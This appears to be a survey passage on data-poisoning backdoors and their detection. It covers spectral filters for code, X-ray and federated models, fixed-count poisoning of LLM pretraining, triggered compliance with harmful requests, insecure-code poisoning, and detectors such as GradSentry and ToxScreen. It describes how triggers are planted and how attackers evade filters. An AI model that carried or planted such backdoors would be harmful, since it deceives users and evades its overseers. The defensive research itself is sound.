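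Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they worry that an advanced AI system might cooperate when it recognises signs of training and behave differently otherwise. They admit the analogy is imperfect, because nobody would choose that system's trigger at random. They also think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce scrambled circuits like theirs, and that access to the training data might help a defender.

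*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an attacker who only supplies data can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender can learn any rule such an attacker can plant from no more labelled examples than the attacker used, because the same training would produce a copy of it.

The paper tests this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's copy reached 85–93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, the accuracy of both models stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

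The result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting one, and it requires the training inputs to resemble the inputs the attacker will later use the backdoor on. Mislabelled attacks meet this requirement, but the label-consistent attack apparently doesn't, because its poisoned training inputs are perturbed pictures of the target class, and the attacker then uses the trigger on ordinary pictures of other classes.

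A user may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The approach is modeled on a method for correcting a program that adds numbers in a system that wraps around, like a clock, and gives wrong answers on some inputs. To calculate x + y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives the original problem. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

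They prove that similar methods work for learned models when the correct answers roughly follow certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Nobody has shown that the correct answers for telling birds from planes follow such a function. Their proofs assume nothing about the suspect model, but they also prove that no method of this kind can work for every data distribution.

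## Does the spectral method carry over to code, language and medical models?

CIFAR-10 suits the spectral filter because every picture has one of ten labels, the classes are equally large, and the defender can afford to train a network twice. Models that write text are trained without such labels, medical collections often have unequal classes, and a large language model costs far too much to train a second time just to check its data.

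### Code models and the missing classes

A code summarisation model takes a function and writes a sentence describing it. Two functions rarely get the same sentence, so a defender can't sort the training examples into classes and usually treats the whole dataset as one class instead. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) does this with the 768 numbers that CodeT5's encoder, the part that reads the input, computes for each snippet.

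With one big class, the filter has to handle every natural difference between functions, such as length and purpose. The poison is also a smaller share of the data the filter examines. If an attacker mislabels 1% of CIFAR-10, those images make up about 9% of the target class, but 1% of a code dataset is still only 1% when the whole dataset is one class.

Triggers in code also vary more than a coloured pixel does. A fixed trigger inserts the same useless line into every poisoned function. A grammatical trigger generates a different useless line each time, and an adaptive trigger renames variables to suit the surrounding code. Poisoned examples may then shift in several directions. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) credits Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi with the standard remedy of scoring each example along the top k directions instead of only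 the first.

The two-number example shows why this can help. With 2% poison, axis A was the top direction and the filter caught almost nothing. If the defender instead sums the squared distances along both axes, clean examples score about 5 on average and poisoned ones about 40. But each extra direction also adds ordinary variation, which eventually hides the trigger's effect, as it did in the 64-number version.

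*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested how much these choices matter. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of Python functions with each kind of trigger, to make the model summarise any triggered function as being loaded safely from disk. All nine attacks worked 100% of the time before filtering. The researchers tried 28 versions of the filter against each attack, combining seven values of k from 1 to 50, two models to supply the representations (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and two removal rates (10% and 15% of the data). They did not compare layers. Earlier work usually used k = 10 and removed 1.5 times the poisoned share.

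| Trigger | Poisoned share of the dataset | Attack success after filtering, usual settings | Attack success after filtering, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

With 1% poison, the usual settings already reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero. The researchers conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal for six of the nine attacks and that the best ones lowered attack success by 41.7 points on average. But their table shows a lower success rate for only five, and the average includes a sixth attack whose success rate was zero under both settings. They also chose the best settings after seeing the results, which a defender can't do. The percentages seem to come from small samples.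 For instance, the two figures for the fixed trigger at 5% exactly match 56 and 16 successes out of 57.

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At 1% poison, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the filter used one to three directions, but only 10.8% when it used ten or more. This fits the idea that the first few directions capture natural variation and the trigger appears in later ones. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%. CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones.

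No version was best against every attack, so a defender would have to know something about the attack to choose one. The researchers suggest that a suspiciously high test score is a clue to the share of poisoned data, if the attacker has poisoned the test data as heavily as the training data. In their experiments, the score rose from 17.7 to about 26 with 10% poison but barely changed with 1%.

They also warn against judging a filter by the share of poison it removes, which had almost no correlation with attack success after retraining at 5% and 10% poisoning. They recommend using the share of the remaining data that is clean, which correlated better. The reason is unclear, because at a given poisoned share the two measures should rank the 28 versions almost identically. In a further test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, raising k from 10 to 50 cut the success rate of a grammatical trigger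 from 100% to 50%, while the recommended measure stayed at 99.9568%. A fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Poison without a trigger

Improta tested the filter on an attack that uses no trigger and so is not strictly a backdoor attack. The attacker takes training pairs of a task description and code, keeps the description, and replaces the code with an insecure version that does the same job. The model then learns to write insecure code for similar requests.

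Improta trained three code generators on about 1,200 examples, 5% to 20% of them poisoned, and compared three defences. One was Semgrep, which scans code for known security flaws without running it. Improta scored each defence by F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Method | Best F1 score at 20% poison |
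|---|---|
| Spectral filter | 0.34 |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 |
| Semgrep | 0.70 |

The spectral filter's best result came with a model called CodeT5+. Half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned examples. Judging by its scores, it flagged about 120 examples in nearly every run, so when 240 were poisoned it could have found at most half of them. Improta reads the higher F1 scores at higher poisoned shares as a sign that the filter improves when poison is plentiful, but random flagging would also score higher then. With CodeT5+, flagged examples were about two and a half times as likely to be poisoned as randomly picked ones, both at 5% poisoning and at 20%. With CodeBERT at 20%, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, far below the 20% expected from picking at random.

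The set-up probably explains much of this. The filter used the encoder's output, and in these models the encoder processes the description, which the attacker did not change. Two examples with the same description therefore get the same representation, whether or not the code is safe. At best, the filter could detect that the attacker had favoured certain kinds of task. Semgrep scans the code itself, where the change is. It found around 60% of the poison at every level, but also raised 91 false alarms on 1,200 clean examples.

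### Chest X-rays

Medical image classifiers do have classes, so the original method applies directly. Tamang tested it on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, by pasting a small white patch onto pneumonia scans and labelling them as normal. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the 4,708 training images, with five training runs at each level.

The study's main proposal combines the spectral filter with activation clustering. Half of each image's score comes from its spectral rank within its class, and half from a yes-or-no flag from the clustering. The clustering raises a flag only if the smaller of its two clusters holds at most 35% of the class, because without this limit it would find a suspicious cluster in every clean class.

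| Poisoned share of the training set | Spectral ranking quality (AUROC) | Poison caught by clustering | Combined ranking quality (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |

The combined score beat the spectral score each time, but clustering alone was almost perfect, and Tamang does not claim that the combination improves on it. In one run with 5% poison, clustering found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. Requiring both methods to agree reduced the number found to 145.

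The same run shows that a ranking score can make a filter look better than it is. The spectral filter had an AUROC of 0.941, rated "excellent" in the software's report, but only 31% of the 235 images with the highest spectral scores were poisoned.

Spectral ranking got worse as poison increased, though less sharply than in Tamang's CIFAR-10 tests. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the poison made up 28% of the "normal" class, compared with half of the target class on CIFAR-10. Clustering also failed in that CIFAR-10 test, flagging nothing. Tamang did not inspect the clusters but suggests that both were larger than the 35% limit. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering wrongly flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of the images in two of five runs and none in the others, for reasons Tamang could not identify.

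A bright square on a thumbnail is an easy trigger, so these results provide little evidence about subtle triggers in full-size scans. They do show that the spectral method can work on a small medical dataset with unequal classes.

### Training spread over many parties

In federated learning, each participant has to run the filter on their own data. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 participants, of whom 20 to 40 were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their data. Each participant's software uses the spectral filter and clustering to flag suspicious images, then trains a small image generator on the images that either method flagged. The server averages the generators, uses the average to produce 1,000 artificial suspicious images, and trains the finished model to give no clear answer on them.

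Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. Without the spectral step, attack success averaged 5.8% and accuracy 70.7% across the nine reported conditions, so in this system the filter mainly protected accuracy. The filter can be imprecise because the defence never deletes the images it flags. But the defence assumes that malicious participants run the software honestly, and the server needs 500 clean images.

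### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Large language models learn from text collected across the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had long described attacks by the share of data an attacker controls, and even 0.1% of a web-scale collection is an enormous amount of text.

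They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

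The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a trained model with a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000.

Nobody tested the spectral filter in these experiments, but their result and the filter's mathematics together suggest that it may have trouble with larger datasets. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the poisoned share ε shrinks as the dataset grows, and the separation required by Tran and colleagues' lemma grows as 1/√ε. From the smallest model to the largest, ε falls by a factor of about 22, so the required separation becomes about 4.7 times as large.

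The difficulty isn't limited to the worst case covered by the lemma. Poison at a distance g from the clean data adds about εg² to the variance. For the poison to determine the top direction, this added variance has to exceed the clean data's largest variance in any direction, so g has to be roughly 1/√ε of the corresponding standard deviations. If we treat shares of tokens as shares of documents, that is about 170 standard deviations for the smallest model and 790 for the largest. The poisoned planes in the MIT experiments were about 4 standard deviations from the birds.

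Whitening, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in SPECTRE, would help in principle. Wang and colleagues later proved a theorem for this kind of filter in which the required distance grows only with the square root of log(1/ε), so it rises by at most 14% from the smallest model to the largest. But the theorem also requires a dataset that grows as 1/ε³, and with a fixed number of poisoned documents the dataset grows only as 1/ε. A defender might do better by filtering smaller groups, such as all the pages from one website, where the poison would make up a larger share. Very little clean data would be lost, since removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned documents takes out only 375 of more than 100 million.

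Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the safety training that follows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do in models that carry out tasks. In a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data left a trigger that fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later training stages. The smaller share is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' attack. Each result comes from a single training run.

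Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor was meant to make a model with 8 billion parameters answer in German when the user's name was Michael. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but the backdoor worked once the researchers mixed in clean examples. When they held the total at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero with all of it poisoned. The clean examples presumably teach the model what to do when the trigger is absent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

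### Looking inside language models

Some researchers have applied the spectral filter to language almost unchanged. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a study of social media posts about health, applies it to poisoned examples in a model's prompt. The representations come from a small, separate sentence model that never trained on the poisoned data. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, relied on training with poisoned data to amplify the trigger.

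Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, also look for a spectral trace in training data, but in each example separately. For every fine-tuning example they compute the gradient, meaning the change to the weights that the example calls for, in the layer that produces the model's output words. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … describe how the change spreads over different directions. Zhao and colleagues take the 16 largest, divide each by their sum to get fractions pⱼ, and calculate

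H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

H is 0 if the whole change lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. They expect the changes from clean examples to reinforce a few directions the model already uses, and those from poisoned examples to be more spread out because the model also has to learn the link between trigger and response.

Unlike the MIT method, this one doesn't need classes or a minimum amount of poison. Zhao and colleagues report that it works when 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned. In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four triggers, it found every poisoned example, and no attack worked after fine-tuning. It also raised many false alarms. On one dataset, its F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.73 imply that more than two in five flagged examples were clean, and that it flagged 8–10% of all the clean data.

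All the attacks in these tests added the same sentence to the answers, an invitation to click on a malicious link. An answer that ends with such an unrelated sentence may produce an unusual gradient whatever the trigger is, so the tests don't show how the method would handle poisoned answers that look normal.

Both methods require the training data, and people who download a finished language model rarely have it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do without it. They take a second, trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal representations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences over all layers:

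s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the representations of prompt x in layer l of the suspect and the trusted model. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, and the difference should be large near the trigger.

Like the MIT method, this one subtracts what is normal and inspects what is left. Tran and colleagues subtract a class average that includes the poisoned examples, then inspect the remainder along one direction. Haselhorst and colleagues use a whole model, kept free of poison, as their estimate of normal. The MIT filter picks out training examples to delete, while Haselhorst and colleagues' method picks out prompts that give clues to the trigger and leaves the backdoor in place.

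One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the directions of the representations, triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that required two conditions, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. The method can only flag prompts that the defender thinks to try, and the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers in their pool of 518. They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its representations close to the trusted model's, much as Tan and Shokri trained networks to evade the spectral filter. They report that this attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour.

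Triggered prompts don't always look like outliers, though. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved a harmful request's representation towards those of harmless requests and away from those of other harmful ones. A detector that flags prompts whose representations are far from those of harmless requests could miss the triggered prompts.

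*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger, and broke their representations down into many simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the response. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. The researchers knew the triggers, which a defender would not.

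*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a defender can do without that knowledge. The researchers built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger never found it, though they found other phrases that made the models misbehave. Ranking about 24,000 random tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves. A real defender would have to guess it first, which is much harder when the trigger is a long phrase or a style of writing.
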